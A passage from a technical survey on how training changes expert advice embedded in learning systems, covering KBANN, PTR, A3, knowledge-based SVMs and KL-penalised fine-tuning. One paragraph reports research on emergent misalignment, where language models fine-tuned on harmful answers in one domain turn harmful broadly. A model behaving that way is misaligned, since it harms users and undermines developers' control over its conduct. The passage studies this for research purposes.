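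One way to check for this is to force a unit on or off and see how the output changes. In the compiled soft-drink network, buy-stock has an activation of 0.69 on example 3. Forcing product-liability on lowers it to 0.06, as the investor wanted. If the output of a trained network barely changes, either the concept has lost its influence or another unit now has the same effect. Forcing groups of similar units on or off together can help distinguish these two cases.

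### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Accuracy on the final answer is poor evidence that a network uses the advisor's concepts, because a network can do well without them. Opitz and Shavlik ran REGENT from a starting population of random networks, with no rules from the biologist and so no units that began as the biologist's terms. Starting from the rules gave significantly lower error on all three tasks, but the random start still did well. Its error was 5.1 per cent on promoters, against 4.2 per cent when every starting network came from the rules, and 6.3 against 4.1 per cent on splice junctions.

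Even when the rules are fixed, a network that has to learn the concepts can learn the wrong ones. Marconato and colleagues study systems in which a network recognises concepts and fixed rules turn those concepts into an answer. They call it a "reasoning shortcut" when such a system reaches the right answers through the wrong concepts.

The soft-drink theory shows how many ways the terms can change meaning while the advice stays correct. Suppose a network takes in company reports and outputs whether demand is rising and whether a lawsuit is likely. A fixed rule then recommends buying if demand is rising and no lawsuit is likely. The network trains only on the correct buying decisions. Only one of the four combinations of the two concepts leads to "buy", so the network must get that one right. It can report each of the other three as any of those three, because they all lead to "don't buy".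 Assuming the network treats all companies with the same combination alike, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of assigning the concepts give perfect answers, and only one of them is what the investor meant.

More examples of buying decisions would not reduce that number, since all 27 already give the right answer in every case. The mistakes would matter if someone used a concept for another purpose. An insurer that used the same network to find which companies faced lawsuits could get wrong answers about any company whose stock the investor shouldn't buy.

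A concept can also look right and carry extra information. Concept bottleneck models are networks that first score named concepts and then compute their answer from those scores. A score is usually a number between 0 and 1, so it can hold more than a yes or no. Researchers call this extra information "leakage". Suppose the increased-demand unit is at 0.7 and the weights into buy-stock are as compiled. Raising product-liability from 0.02 to 0.40 lowers the buy-stock activation from 0.67 to 0.31, which changes the decision from "buy" to "don't buy". Someone who counted every score below 0.5 as "no" would still read "no liability" in both cases. Training could lead the network to use scores below 0.5 to signal something else, such as thin profits, without making the concept look wrong.

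One check is to round every concept score to 0 or 1 and measure accuracy again. A large drop would suggest that the answers depend on more than the named concepts, although rounding can also remove real uncertainty. Results from older networks give some idea of where to look. Towell and colleagues found that units from the advisor's rules were almost always close to fully on or fully off after training. This was less reliably true of the units they had added, and they sometimes had to steepen the activation function to push those units towards 0 or 1.

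Words can shift in the same way when systems use them to communicate. In 2019, Lee, Cho and Kiela wrote about language drift, in which agents that train together on a shared task stop using words in their ordinary sense. For example, one system might read company reports and write a short note to another, which decides whether to buy. If training rewards both only for profitable decisions, "lawsuit likely" could come to mean "don't buy for any reason". A person reading the note would then misunderstand it, though the second system would not. The labelled-concept test still applies. The advisor labels the reports for likely lawsuits, and someone compares those labels with the notes.

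### When labels on the terms are enough

Labels on intermediate concepts can reveal a shift in meaning, and they can also serve as training data. When Wogulis supplied such labels for eight concepts in the student-loan theory, the revisions came much closer to the correct rules. In the example with 27 possible assignments, labels for both concepts in all four combinations leave only the intended assignment.

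Labelling only some of the concepts helps less. If the investor labels lawsuits but not demand, four of the 27 assignments remain, and three of those misreport demand for some of the companies that face lawsuits. Labelling demand but not lawsuits also leaves four. If two inputs always occur together in the labelled cases, as popular-product and established-market do in the six soft-drink examples, the network can still attach a concept to the wrong input.

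Labels can't supply a missing term either, but they can help reveal that one is missing. Suppose the investor labels examples 3, 4 and 5 as having rising demand and no product liability. The right answer is "buy" for example 3 and "don't buy" for the other two, so no rule that uses only those two concepts can get all three right. If the network matches the concept labels with clear yes-or-no values and has no other route from the inputs to the answer, it will get at least one of them wrong. The investor can learn from that mistake that the theory needs another concept. But if the scores can take any value between 0 and 1, leakage can hide the gap again.

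The labels used for checking should be separate from those used in training, since a network can learn particular labelled cases without learning the concept. A unit that passes the test can still change meaning in the next round of training, especially if that round uses only final answers or rewards. An auditor can repeat the test after every round with the advisor's same labelled cases, as long as the concept still means the same thing to the advisor.

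## Deciding whether a change corrects the advice or departs from it

The checks so far can show that training changed a piece of advice, but not whether the advisor should welcome the change. That depends on whether the original advice and the training signal (the labels or rewards) were right. Here, advice is right if it gives the answers the advisor would give after thinking carefully about its purpose. A signal is right if the advisor would agree with its labels or want what it rewards.

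### Four cases

| | Training signal right | Training signal wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | The rule had no need to change. Any change is a side effect, so restore the rule and look for the fault elsewhere. | The change is a departure. Correct the labels or the reward and train again. |
| Advice wrong | The change may be a correction, if it falls on the part of the advice that was wrong. | Neither version is reliable. Collect new evidence. |

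Training can change a rule even when both the rule and the labels are right. For example, if the investor's theory has no term for thin profits, training may make product-liability stand in for it. The remedy is to add the missing term and restore the old rule.

Training may leave wrong advice unchanged when the signal is also wrong. If the answer is yes or no, a rule and a label that are both wrong about a case must match, so training on that case won't correct the rule. This is a danger when the labels and the rule have the same origin. For example, if the investor's assistant labelled old cases by applying the investor's own rules, a perfect score on those labels would be no evidence that the rules were good.

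The following steps help to tell the four cases apart:

1. Find the cases where the original and refined rules give different answers.
2. Check whether any training labels contradict the original rules on those cases. If none do, the change is probably a side effect of training on other cases.
3. If some labels do contradict the rules, ask someone who has seen neither the rules nor the labels to judge those cases afresh.
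4. Compare the change with the advisor's recorded reason, and ask whether someone who knew only the reason would have predicted it.
5. Try both versions on new cases from a different source, chosen because the two versions disagree about them.

If the fresh judgments support the labels and the reason fits the change, the change is probably a correction. If they support the original rule, the change is a departure. If they support the labels but the change doesn't fit the reason, training has probably repaired the wrong part of the theory, as A3 did when it put the condition about leaving school into the definition of a part-time student.

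The number of contradicting labels also matters. Only examples 4 and 5 contradict the investor's view of popular products in established markets, and two recording errors could explain both.

High accuracy after training can't replace these steps. Towell and Shavlik found in their 1994 tests that KBANN could make good use of domain theories containing a lot of misinformation, so an accurate refined network is weak evidence that the advice was right or that what remains of it is what the advisor meant.

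### The promoter rules before and after training

The promoter rules suit this procedure because the biology behind them is documented. Biologists published the findings and computer scientists turned them into rules, so a change could depart from what the computer scientists wrote and still bring the rules closer to what the biologists meant.

A protein binds to a promoter at two sites, called minus 35 and minus 10 because they lie roughly that many letters before the point where the cell starts copying the gene. The theory's conformation rules, which describe the twist of the DNA, are meant to ensure that the two sites line up. This is how the theory compares with the rules that Towell and Shavlik extracted with MofN after training:

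| Part of the theory | Original rules | Rules after training |
|---|---|---|
| Promoter | contact at both sites, and conformation | contact at both sites |
| Minus 35 | four exact patterns of five or six letters | one exact pattern, one "three of five", two weighted sums |
| Minus 10 | four exact patterns of three to six letters | one count with exceptions, three weighted sums |
| Conformation | four exact patterns of three to 17 letters | none |

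The original theory rejected every promoter in the data. None of its rules contains a negation, so the only way to make it accept a promoter is to loosen at least one of them. The way training loosened the rules can therefore help show whether it found what the biologists meant, but the loosening alone is no evidence that it did.

The biologists' lists gave the most probable letter at each position, not one that every promoter has, so requiring an exact match misrepresents them. For a rough calculation, suppose that each site has six listed letters and that each letter is present in 85 per cent of promoters, independently of the others. (That is the figure for T-A-T at the minus 10 site, and other letters may be less common.) A rule that requires all six letters at both sites then accepts only 14 per cent of promoters. One that requires at least four of the six at each site accepts 91 per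 cent, and still accepts only about 0.14 per cent of random DNA. Someone who had read the papers but never seen the trained network could therefore have predicted that partial matching would work better.

The labels support the same conclusion. One of the three publications behind the rules, a 1983 compilation by Hawley and McClure, also supplied all 53 promoters. Because the biologists themselves had listed these sequences as promoters, the examples are good evidence of what they meant, though a poor independent test of the biology. A rule that rejects all 53 can hardly be faithful to their findings.

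Towell and Shavlik add that the extracted rules can be rewritten in a form very similar to a weight matrix, which gives a score to each letter at each position and adds up the scores. Biologists already used weight matrices to describe promoters, so the refined rules are arguably closer than the originals to the biologists' own descriptions, although it seems nobody asked biologists whether they agreed.

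A single rule can contain both a change expected from the biology and one that isn't, so these grounds don't justify approving the whole refined theory. One of the new minus 10 rules gives 3.0 points to each of four letters from the original pattern and 1.8 points to each of two further letters, a G and an A. The total must be more than 10. All four main letters give 12 points, which is enough. Three give 9, so they need at least one of the further letters, and two can't reach 10 even with both. Given partial matching, we would expect one letter to make up for another. But no original minus 10 rule includes a G. The G may reflect something real about promoters or a chance pattern in 53 of them, and testing the rule on new promoters from another source would be the way to find out.

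The comparison also shows that the six-letter minus 35 rule had no effect of its own before training, because another rule already accepted any sequence with five of those six letters in place. Training loosened the rule to "three of five" and made it influential. Someone who tracked only the rule's text would think training had relaxed existing advice, when in practice the rule was new.

### The missing conformation rules

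The conformation rules need a separate judgment because training dropped them altogether. EITHER, a program that edits the original rules directly, also dropped them. A third program, LINUS, adds the conclusion of each original rule to the data as a yes-or-no feature and then learns a decision tree. LINUS seldom used the conformation features. Towell and Shavlik inferred that letters outside the two binding sites matter less than the conformation hypothesis suggests, and presented this as an example of machine learning providing evidence about a biological theory.

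The agreement makes it unlikely that the result is a quirk of one program. But all three learned from the same sequences and started from the same wording of the rules, so an error in either would have affected them all.

The wording of the conformation patterns was a serious obstacle. One pattern requires 17 exact letters and two others require at least eight, so they have the same fault as the contact rules, only worse. Because the original theory requires conformation, a program that edits the theory has to loosen or remove these patterns before it can accept most promoters, whether or not twist matters in the cell. In LINUS, the patterns were features that were probably true of very few sequences, and such features are of little use in a decision tree.

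A network can loosen a rule gradually only if the rule comes close to applying. With KBANN's usual settings, an eight-letter pattern becomes a unit with a bias of 30. A sequence that matches five of the eight letters gives a weighted sum of 20 and an activation of about 0.00005, and at that level training barely changes the unit. A five-letter contact rule with four letters matched has an activation of 0.12, which is high enough for training to change it substantially. So the network could loosen the contact rules much more easily than the longer conformation rules. Training could also have loosened the shortest conformation pattern, which has only three letters, so its disappearance is better evidence against it.

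The examples were also a poor test of twist. The conformation rules were meant to ensure that two good binding sites lined up. Testing them requires sequences that have both sites intact but fail as promoters because the sites are out of line. The non-promoters came from DNA that doesn't bind the protein at all, so probably few of them, if any, were of this kind. If binding sites alone are enough to separate the two groups, a rule about alignment won't help any learner, however many are tried.

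Agreement between learners trained on the same data is therefore evidence about which rules help to fit those data. It isn't evidence that the advisor never meant the rule, and here it is fairly weak evidence that the rule is false. The labels are probably right, but the advice may be right too. Laboratory tests on promoters with altered spacing between the binding sites would help to settle this. Until then, it would be sensible to record the conformation rules as "dropped, not refuted" and to note that the refined theory may wrongly accept sequences whose binding sites are misaligned.

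### Asking an expert

When it is unclear from the data whether a change is welcome, one can ask an expert in the field. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, did this with rules that screen patients for early dementia. The rules came from patient records rather than refined advice, but they raised the same problem because they used two existing memory tests in ways the tests' designers never intended.

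In both tests, patients answer simple questions, such as what the date is, and a doctor adds up the errors. More errors suggest dementia. A rule-learning program called FOCL used the answers to each question to produce lists of rules to try in order. One list began by classifying a patient as normal if the patient had more than five years of education, did not know the date and could not name a nearby street.

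Pazzani and colleagues then stopped FOCL from using any condition in the wrong direction, so that a wrong answer could count only as a sign of impairment. They also required greater age to count towards impairment and more education to count against it. Over 50 random splits of the data, with 210 patients for training and 105 for testing, accuracy was 90.7 per cent with these constraints and 90.6 per cent without them. The unconstrained lists averaged 4.65 conditions, of which 2.13 broke the constraints, so nearly half the conditions ran against medical expectation and did not improve accuracy. As a check, the researchers reversed all the constraints, and accuracy fell to 88.1 per cent.

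Some of the odd conditions probably came from errors in the training signal. Pazzani and colleagues mention misdiagnosed patients, wrongly recorded answers, and patients who guessed the date correctly. Others came from chance patterns, which are more likely near the end of a rule, where the program chooses conditions using fewer patients. Sometimes a sensible condition and a senseless one fit the data equally well, and the program happened to pick the senseless one. In earlier work that the paper cites, Murphy and Pazzani found more than 25,000 decision trees consistent with the same 20 training examples. With so many choices, an expert can often reject a strange rule without losing accuracy.

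To find out whether doctors would care, the researchers produced 16 lists with the constraints and 16 without, each from a random subset of 200 patients. They printed each list on its own sheet and showed them in random order to two neurologists, one who had worked on the project for about a year and knew its aims, and one who had no connection with it. For each list, the neurologists rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow the rule in screening patients.

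| | Neurologist on the project | Outside neurologist |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, without constraints | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| Average rating, with constraints | 5.56 | 2.38 |
| Size of correlation between rating and violations | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Size of correlation between rating and number of conditions | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Both differences in average rating were statistically significant (p < 0.001). The ratings were also more closely related to the number of violations than to the length of the rule, although many researchers had measured how understandable a rule is by how short it is. A later study by the same researchers, *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), added data on the risk of intellectual disability. The constrained rules were again at least as accurate, and experts were on average more willing to use them.

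The result with the outside neurologist is more convincing because that person didn't know what the researchers hoped to find. Still, there were only two neurologists, and the significance tests cover variation between lists, not between doctors. Removing the violations also made the rules less objectionable to the outside neurologist but not acceptable, since the average rating was still only 2.38 out of 10.

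### Does acceptance track intent or familiarity?

An expert may reject a rule because it defeats the purpose of a test or because it looks strange. Pazzani and colleagues object that the rejected conditions go against the original intent of the memory tests and don't match the current practice of adding up errors. A rule that counts a wrong answer as a sign of health has both faults, so we can't tell from the ratings which one the neurologists objected to. In the abstract of a talk at Rutgers (2008), Pazzani listed several reasons why experts refuse learned results: they don't make sense, they are hard to understand, or they conflict with what the experts already believed. None of these reasons is quite the same as failing to do what the advisor wanted.

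Satisfying the constraints doesn't guarantee that a rule serves its purpose either. In the constrained list that the paper prints as an example, the last rule before the default classifies any patient with more than 17 years of education as normal. Someone with 18 years of education could fail every question in both tests and still pass the screening. The rule satisfies the constraints because more education is evidence against impairment, but it makes the tests useless for these patients.

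A better study would include rules that are faithful but unfamiliar, such as a memory-test rule that counts an error about the date twice. It would also include rules that are familiar but useless, such as one that adds up the errors in the usual way but sets the threshold so high that it misses most early dementia. Experts could then say separately whether each rule serves the test's purpose and whether they would use it. If they preferred the useless rule to the faithful one, their acceptance would mostly measure familiarity.

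Experts' stated rules can also differ from their practice. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025) describes an earlier test in which researchers compared rules drawn from a radiologist with that radiologist's diagnoses. The two matched in only 18 of 30 cases. The other 12 diagnoses depended on features not among the 11 attributes the rules could use. If training had changed the rules to fit those 12 diagnoses, the radiologist might have rejected the revised rules as unfamiliar while agreeing with every diagnosis they produced.

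This doesn't mean data should overrule the expert. The same paper describes a comparison published in 2012 in which rules learned from data would have classified some cancers as benign, while the expert's rules stayed consistent.

For these reasons it is better to ask an advisor about cases before asking about rules. The most useful cases are those where the original and refined versions lead to different answers, and the advisor should answer them before seeing either version. The advisor can then compare the two texts, in random order and without knowing which is which, and explain any preference. A reason like "We don't do it that way" may not concern the purpose of the advice, as "That would miss a patient who can't remember the address" does.

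### When the advisor has changed their mind or is out of reach

Advisors also learn new things. Suppose the investor now says that sabotage is no longer a worry because every bottler has switched to tamper-proof seals. The purpose of the product-liability rule is still to avoid companies that face lawsuits, but a fact behind the rule has changed. If the investor has instead decided to accept the risk of lawsuits in return for higher profits, the purpose has changed, and the investor is giving new advice.

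In either situation, a network that had already lost the sabotage rule might now suit the investor, but only by luck. Training would still have departed from the advice as it stood then, and the same process might next remove a rule the investor cares about. An auditor should therefore record the new view with its date and use it to decide whether to keep the refined system, but use the old view to judge whether training preserved the advice.

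An advisor's approval is harder to interpret if they changed their mind after seeing the refined rules. People are good at finding reasons for a rule they are shown, and the advisor may also have heard that the new version is more accurate. It helps to ask the advisor about cases where the versions disagree before showing them the refined rules. If their answers already favoured the refined version, the change of mind is probably genuine. If their answers changed only afterwards, they may have adopted the system's view, so their approval is poor evidence that the refined rules reflect what they originally meant.

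Often the advisor is not available to ask. Wogulis opens his dissertation with an employee who inherits a colleague's expert system and finds a problem that it solves incorrectly. He argues for repairing the system rather than rebuilding it, because rebuilding would throw away the experience that the predecessor put into it. For the same reason, it makes sense to keep any part of the old advice that the evidence doesn't clearly contradict.

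The best substitutes for an absent advisor are the reasons and labelled cases they left behind, followed by the sources they relied on. The promoter papers were good substitutes because they explained why partial matches should count and what the conformation rules were for. In medicine, a written protocol can help. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability* (Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues, 2024) compares trained models with such protocols, which are often written as rules. But a protocol represents what a profession agreed on, and an individual advisor may have had good reason to differ from it.

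Other experts can judge whether a refined rule is sensible, but they can't report what the absent advisor meant. Their scores are also hard to compare. The two neurologists' ratings of the same lists differed by about three points on average, so a score of 3 might mean approval from one doctor and rejection from another. Asking each expert to compare the original and refined versions avoids this problem.

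If the evidence still doesn't show whether a change is a correction or a departure, the choice can depend on which mistake would cost more. An investor who keeps the sabotage rule when it is out of date will miss some good purchases, while one who drops it when it is still needed will buy into companies about to face lawsuits. An investor who fears the lawsuits more should keep the rule for popular products in unsafe packaging and can use the refined theory for everything else.

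## Limiting how far training can move the advice

Judging changes after training takes time and often an expert, so some builders also limit the changes during training. Their methods weigh fit to the examples against a measure of how far the advice has moved. The measure might count edits to the text, weight those edits by the advisor's confidence, add up shifts in the rules' thresholds, or compare the system's answers before and after training. The choice of measure is important because a method only limits the changes that its measure counts as large.

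### Repairing rules with few edits

EITHER, one of the programs that dropped the conformation rules, edits rules as text. In *Changing the Rules*, Ourston and Mooney use explanations of the examples to decide where to make corrections, to preserve as much of the original structure as they can. Koppel and colleagues describe EITHER as listing the partial proofs of each example and looking for the smallest set of rules and conditions whose repair would satisfy all the examples.

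A partial proof is a proof that is missing one or more conditions. In example 2 of the soft-drink data, the packaging is unsafe, the market is new, and the right answer is "buy". One partial proof lacks only superior-flavor. Another, which uses the rule about established markets, lacks both popular-product and established-market. The smallest repair is therefore to superior-flavor. A separate learning component derives any new conditions from the examples.

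The number of partial proofs in this search can grow exponentially with the size of the theory, even for one example. EITHER also can't handle a negated intermediate concept, so it could not use the investor's actual rules, which include "not product-liability".

Fitting the data also takes priority over making few repairs. *A Multistrategy Approach to Theory Refinement* (Mooney and Ourston, 1994) guarantees that the revised theory will be consistent with the training examples, so EITHER will change the rules to match a label even if the label is wrong.

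Wogulis's program A3 does handle negation, and it uses edit distance during its search:

1. For each misclassified example, find every single fact that would correct the answer if A3 assumed it to be true, or to be false.
2. Choose the assumption that corrects the most examples. In a tie, choose the one furthest from the final answer, and if that is also a tie, choose at random.
3. Try to repair the rules that use the assumed fact, and separately the rules that define it. Possible repairs include deleting, replacing, negating or adding a condition, and deleting or adding a whole rule.
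4. Keep the most accurate result. If two are equally accurate, keep the one closer to the original theory.
5. Repeat until accuracy stops improving.

A3 uses edit distance only to break ties, so it selects a revision that gets one more example right over one that is twenty edits closer to the advice. The advisor can fully protect part of the theory by marking it as background knowledge, which A3 never repairs.

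For the soft-drink theory, the random choice in step 2 can decide whether the concern about sabotage remains. Examples 4 and 5 should both be "don't buy". The tied assumptions that would correct them include that the market was not established and that the packaging was unsafe. If A3 picks the first, it can add celebrity-endorsement to the demand rule, as PTR does. If it picks the second, it can replace unsafe-packaging in the product-liability rule with "no celebrity-endorsement", as the rival to PTR's revision does. Each repair takes one edit and corrects both examples without making any others wrong.

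A3 could also keep the old product-liability rule and add a second one for popular products without an endorsement. Wogulis's definition counts this as one edit too, because it treats the new rule as a copy of the old one with one condition replaced. But when accuracy and distance are both tied, A3 replaces a condition rather than adding a rule, so it would discard the old rule about sabotage even though keeping it would neither reduce accuracy nor increase distance.

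### Using the advisor's confidence

PTR lets the advisor say which edits should count as large. It uses the advisor's confidence in each element, p, to score a revision:

score = (p for every element kept) × (1 − p for every element repaired)

Suppose repairing either of two conditions would correct an example, and the advisor's confidence is 0.8 in the first condition and 0.99 in the second. Repairing only the first scores 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198, while repairing only the second scores 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. The first revision scores about 25 times as high, although each repairs one condition. Koppel and colleagues call the negative logarithm of this score "radicality", and PTR searches for the least radical revision that gets every example right.

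PTR takes the examples one at a time and adjusts the confidences, rather than comparing all possible revisions. In the soft-drink theory, example 2 lowers the confidence in superior-flavor from 0.8 to 0.15. It lowers the confidences in popular-product and established-market, which are in the other demand rule, only from 0.8 to 0.69, because removing either one alone would not have produced the right answer. Once the confidence in an element falls below a threshold, here 0.1, PTR deletes the element if no example needs it. Otherwise, PTR looks for a condition that separates the examples that need the element from those it harms, which is how celebrity-endorsement got into the rule about established markets.

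Only a confidence of exactly 1 guarantees that an element never changes. If some examples are still wrong after PTR has gone through them all, it raises the threshold slightly and repeats the process, until the threshold eventually reaches 1. An element with a confidence of 0.99 is therefore unlikely to be repaired while there are alternatives, but it still can be. High confidence in some elements also shifts the changes to others. If the investor were nearly certain of popular-product and established-market, example 2 alone would push the confidence in superior-flavor almost to zero.

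PTR gives a confidence of 1 to the conditions inside its own additions so that it will later replace an addition whole instead of editing it. After training, a condition with high confidence in the revised theory may therefore be one that no person proposed.

To test whether better confidences help, Koppel and colleagues planted up to 15 errors in an artificial theory. When they raised the confidence of the sound elements and lowered that of the faulty ones, PTR needed fewer examples to finish and was more accurate on new cases. They could do this only because they knew where the errors were, and it remains open how often real advisors place their confidence well. Small mistakes in the confidences seem to matter little. Across 30 artificial theories, small random changes to them altered fewer than 2 per cent of the answers on test cases.

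If the advisor gives no figures, PTR can set them by a formula:

p = C^M / (C^M + 1)

M is roughly the share of cases whose answer the element affects, and C is a large number, one million in the experiments. An element that affects half of all cases gets a confidence of 0.999, one that affects 10 per cent gets 0.80, and one that affects 1 per cent gets 0.53. This makes sense if the aim is to avoid changing many answers at once, but it gives the least protection to rules about rare dangers. If one soft drink in a hundred comes in unsafe packaging, the sabotage rule is among the easiest parts of the theory to change. An advisor who fills in only a few numbers should start with the rules about rare dangers.

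### Putting a price on changes to a rule

A support vector machine is a learner that, in its simplest form, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and answers "yes" if the total is positive. In the knowledge-based version, a piece of advice picks out a region of possible cases and gives the answer for all of them. Earlier designs could disagree with such advice at a cost, but could not alter it. Maclin, Wild and colleagues, in *Refining Rules Incorporated into Knowledge-Based Support Vector Learners Via Successive Linear Programming*, made the boundaries of the region adjustable. Their program, RRSVM, minimises:

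size of the weights + C × errors on the data + μ × disagreement with the refined advice + ρ × total change in the rules' thresholds

(The full version has two penalties for disagreement and a small one on the constant.) The first three terms match the earlier formula for models that keep the advice outside themselves, except that the advice can now change. The last term is new and penalizes that change. If a rule applies when some quantity is at most d, the refined rule applies when it is at most d − δ, and the penalty is ρ for each unit of δ in either direction. A very large ρ keeps the rule as the advisor wrote it, while a small ρ lets the model move the rule to wherever it agrees best with the data.

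The program can't solve for everything at once because two of its unknowns multiply each other. It holds the changes to the rules fixed while it finds the best model, then improves the changes, and repeats these two steps until the changes settle. The result is a local optimum, so a better combination may exist.

Maclin and colleagues first tested RRSVM on artificial data where the correct answer was "yes" whenever 3f₁ − 4f₂ + 0.5 was above 0. Eight other inputs were irrelevant. Their bad advice used the right formula but the wrong threshold, with "yes" as the answer whenever the value was at least −1. With 100 or more training examples, an ordinary knowledge-based machine that had to use this advice did significantly worse than one with no advice. When it could ignore the advice, it did only as well as the machine without any. RRSVM soon matched the machines that had received correct advice.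 Its average change to the threshold settled close to 1, the size of the error the researchers had introduced, and a person could read that number directly without first extracting a rule.

The promoter results are harder to interpret. The researchers combined the contact rules into one, which required at least five of seven letters at the minus 35 site and at least four of eight at the minus 10 site. Their poor version lowered both thresholds to two. RRSVM had the lowest average error when it started from the poor version, though the error was not significantly lower than that of machines with the better advice. In about 60 per cent of runs, RRSVM raised both thresholds. In most other runs, it raised one threshold to between five and seven and left the other unchanged.

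These are quite different rules. In random DNA, where each letter is equally likely, about 55 per cent of sequences have at least two of the seven minus 35 letters. A rule that still requires only two of them therefore hardly tests that site, although the original theory required contact at both sites. The 106 sequences and the way the penalty worked were the same each time, so the penalty did not determine which half of the advice would remain effective.

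Kunapuli, Maclin and Shavlik, in *Advice Refinement in Knowledge-Based SVMs*, extend the method so that training can change the whole condition, including which inputs it uses and how heavily. Their penalty adds up all these changes. In a small example, the advice is to answer "yes" whenever two inputs are both at least 0, but the true rule is that they must add up to at least 2. Changing thresholds can only slide the edges of the advised region. Moving its corner to (1, 1) removes all the mistakes but also removes correct advice about points such as (3, 0). The newer program, arkSVM, can tilt the edges to match the line where the inputs add up to 2.

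Training can also extend advice to cases the advisor never mentioned. Kunapuli and colleagues present this as an advantage, since advice that covers more cases gives the model more guidance. But someone checking the result should separate the cases the advisor decided from those training added, because even an accurate extension isn't something the advisor said.

The first test of arkSVM was to predict which of 768 Pima women would develop diabetes within five years, using rules based on medical guidance. Unrefined advice helped when there were about 30 training examples and mattered less as the number grew. The programs that refined the advice did much better with few examples and ended with lower error. In a second test, the advice was rules of thumb from people who had learned to predict whether a tower in a video game would survive an attack. The arkSVM programs again learned well from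 few examples and outperformed both RRSVM and machines with fixed advice.

The diabetes rules conflict, which shows a weakness in using the same penalty for every change. One rule predicts no diabetes for anyone with a glucose level of 126 or below. Another predicts diabetes for anyone aged 31 or over with a high score for family history. A 40-year-old woman with low glucose and a strong family history falls under both, so at least one rule has to change. The penalty for changing either rule is the same, however strong the medical grounds for each. Separate penalties for each rule, set by the advisor as in PTR, would let training keep the better-supported one.

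In both papers, the researchers also chose the strength of the penalties by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping those that predict best on held-out parts of the training data. That is reasonable when the goal is accuracy, but the penalties are meant to protect the advice from the training data, and this method uses the same data to set their strength. An advisor who wants a rule kept for a reason that the labels don't reflect has to set the penalty strength by hand.

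### Staying close to the earlier model

A language model has no list of rules with thresholds to hold in place. Developers can instead limit how far its answers move during fine-tuning, which is further training on new data or a new reward. For any prompt, the model gives a probability to each possible answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the new probabilities with the old ones:

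KL(new ‖ old) = sum over all answers of: new probability × ln(new probability / old probability)

It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. When developers fine-tune with a reward, they can train the model to maximise:

average reward − β × average KL(new ‖ old)

Suppose a model answers a question about a drinks company with either "buy" or a warning about lawsuits, and the old model outputs "buy" 10 per cent of the time.

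| New probability of "buy" | KL divergence from the old model |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.51 |
| 90% | 1.76 |

The penalty is small for slight shifts and much larger for a reversal. If "buy" earns a reward of 1 and the warning earns nothing, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the old odds of "buy" by e^(1/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. The probability of "buy" then rises from 10 per cent to 23 per cent when β is 1, 45 per cent when it is 0.5, and 94 per cent when it is 0.2. The penalty completely rules out only answers that had zero probability under the old model.

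The penalty is much weaker at keeping rare behaviour. If the old model adds a note about sabotage to 1 per cent of its answers, dropping the note adds about 0.01 to the penalty. The penalty is also averaged over prompts, so a reversal from 10 to 90 per cent on one prompt in a thousand adds less than 0.002, and a reversal on a kind of prompt that never comes up in training adds nothing. Like edit distance, KL divergence also responds to wording. A model that rephrases all its warnings in a way the old model seldom used can receive a larger penalty than one that replaces half of them with "buy".

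Recent experiments suggest that KL divergence tracks some of the abilities that models lose in fine-tuning. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared fine-tuning on rewards with fine-tuning on example answers. Models trained on rewards kept more of their earlier abilities for the same performance on the new task. The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model would forget. But the paper tested abilities such as general knowledge and reasoning, and a model could keep these and still stop following a principle that its developers had trained into it.

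In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) studied models that become harmful on many subjects after fine-tuning on harmful answers about just one, such as medicine. Adding a KL penalty let them train a model whose harmful behaviour stayed within the one subject. Without the penalty, training favoured the general change, which fit the data more efficiently and was more stable. A KL penalty can therefore protect behaviour outside the subject of the training, but only if someone chooses prompts from outside that subject for it to cover.

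The limit also depends on which model counts as the old one. Suppose developers fine-tune a model in eight rounds, raising the probability of "buy" from 10% to 90% in steps of ten percentage points. If they measure KL divergence from the previous round's model each time, the eight divergences add up to about 0.22. Measured from the original model, the same overall change has a divergence of 1.76. A penalty that looks strict in every round can therefore allow the advice to reverse over several rounds. Keeping the first model as the reference avoids this if that model followed the advice. If it had already drifted from what its developers meant, the penalty preserves that drift.

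### Small changes that do harm and wrong advice that stays

Deleting the word "not" from the investor's first rule is a single edit, but it turns the rule into one for buying when demand is rising and lawsuits are likely, which is close to the opposite of what the investor wanted. PTR fixes its confidence in negations at 1, so it can remove the whole condition about lawsuits but can't delete only the "not". A3 lacks this safeguard, since negating a condition is one of its standard repairs.

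Koppel and colleagues warn that counting edits alone favours changes near the final answer, where one edit can affect a great many cases. Counting changed answers alone favours adding each misclassified example to the theory as a special case and leaving everything else as it was. This would fit all six soft-drink examples but would not make the rules any better on a seventh. Weighing edits by their effects, as PTR's default confidences do, avoids both problems but protects rare cases only weakly.

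Limiting how far training can change the advice also preserves mistakes in it. In one of the tests with planted errors, Koppel and colleagues added three unwanted rules to a correct theory. PTR usually found and deleted the one that caused wrong answers, but left the other two because they affected none of the training examples. By PTR's own measure, this was better than restoring the correct theory because it took fewer repairs. Both leftover rules could still cause errors in situations the examples didn't cover. Removing the limits doesn't guarantee that training will correct bad advice either, as the MONKS networks showed.

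There is still good reason for caution, because advice that looks wrong may only need to be read differently. Koppel and colleagues left the promoter rules unchanged but, instead of requiring every condition to hold, used default confidences to score how close each of the 106 sequences came to satisfying them. They labelled the top half as promoters, which classified 94.3 per cent of the sequences correctly. This took no training examples, although it relied on knowing that half the sequences were promoters. When PTR instead revised the rules in the usual way, it cut the 83 conditions to between 32 and 39 on average. Many of the conditions it removed were evidently useful when partial matches counted.

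Wogulis also acknowledges that people should sometimes replace a theory with a very different one, as in a scientific revolution. A preference for small changes works against that. He suggests that simplicity or elegance could count alongside accuracy and distance, but doesn't develop the idea.

### What minimal revision cannot learn

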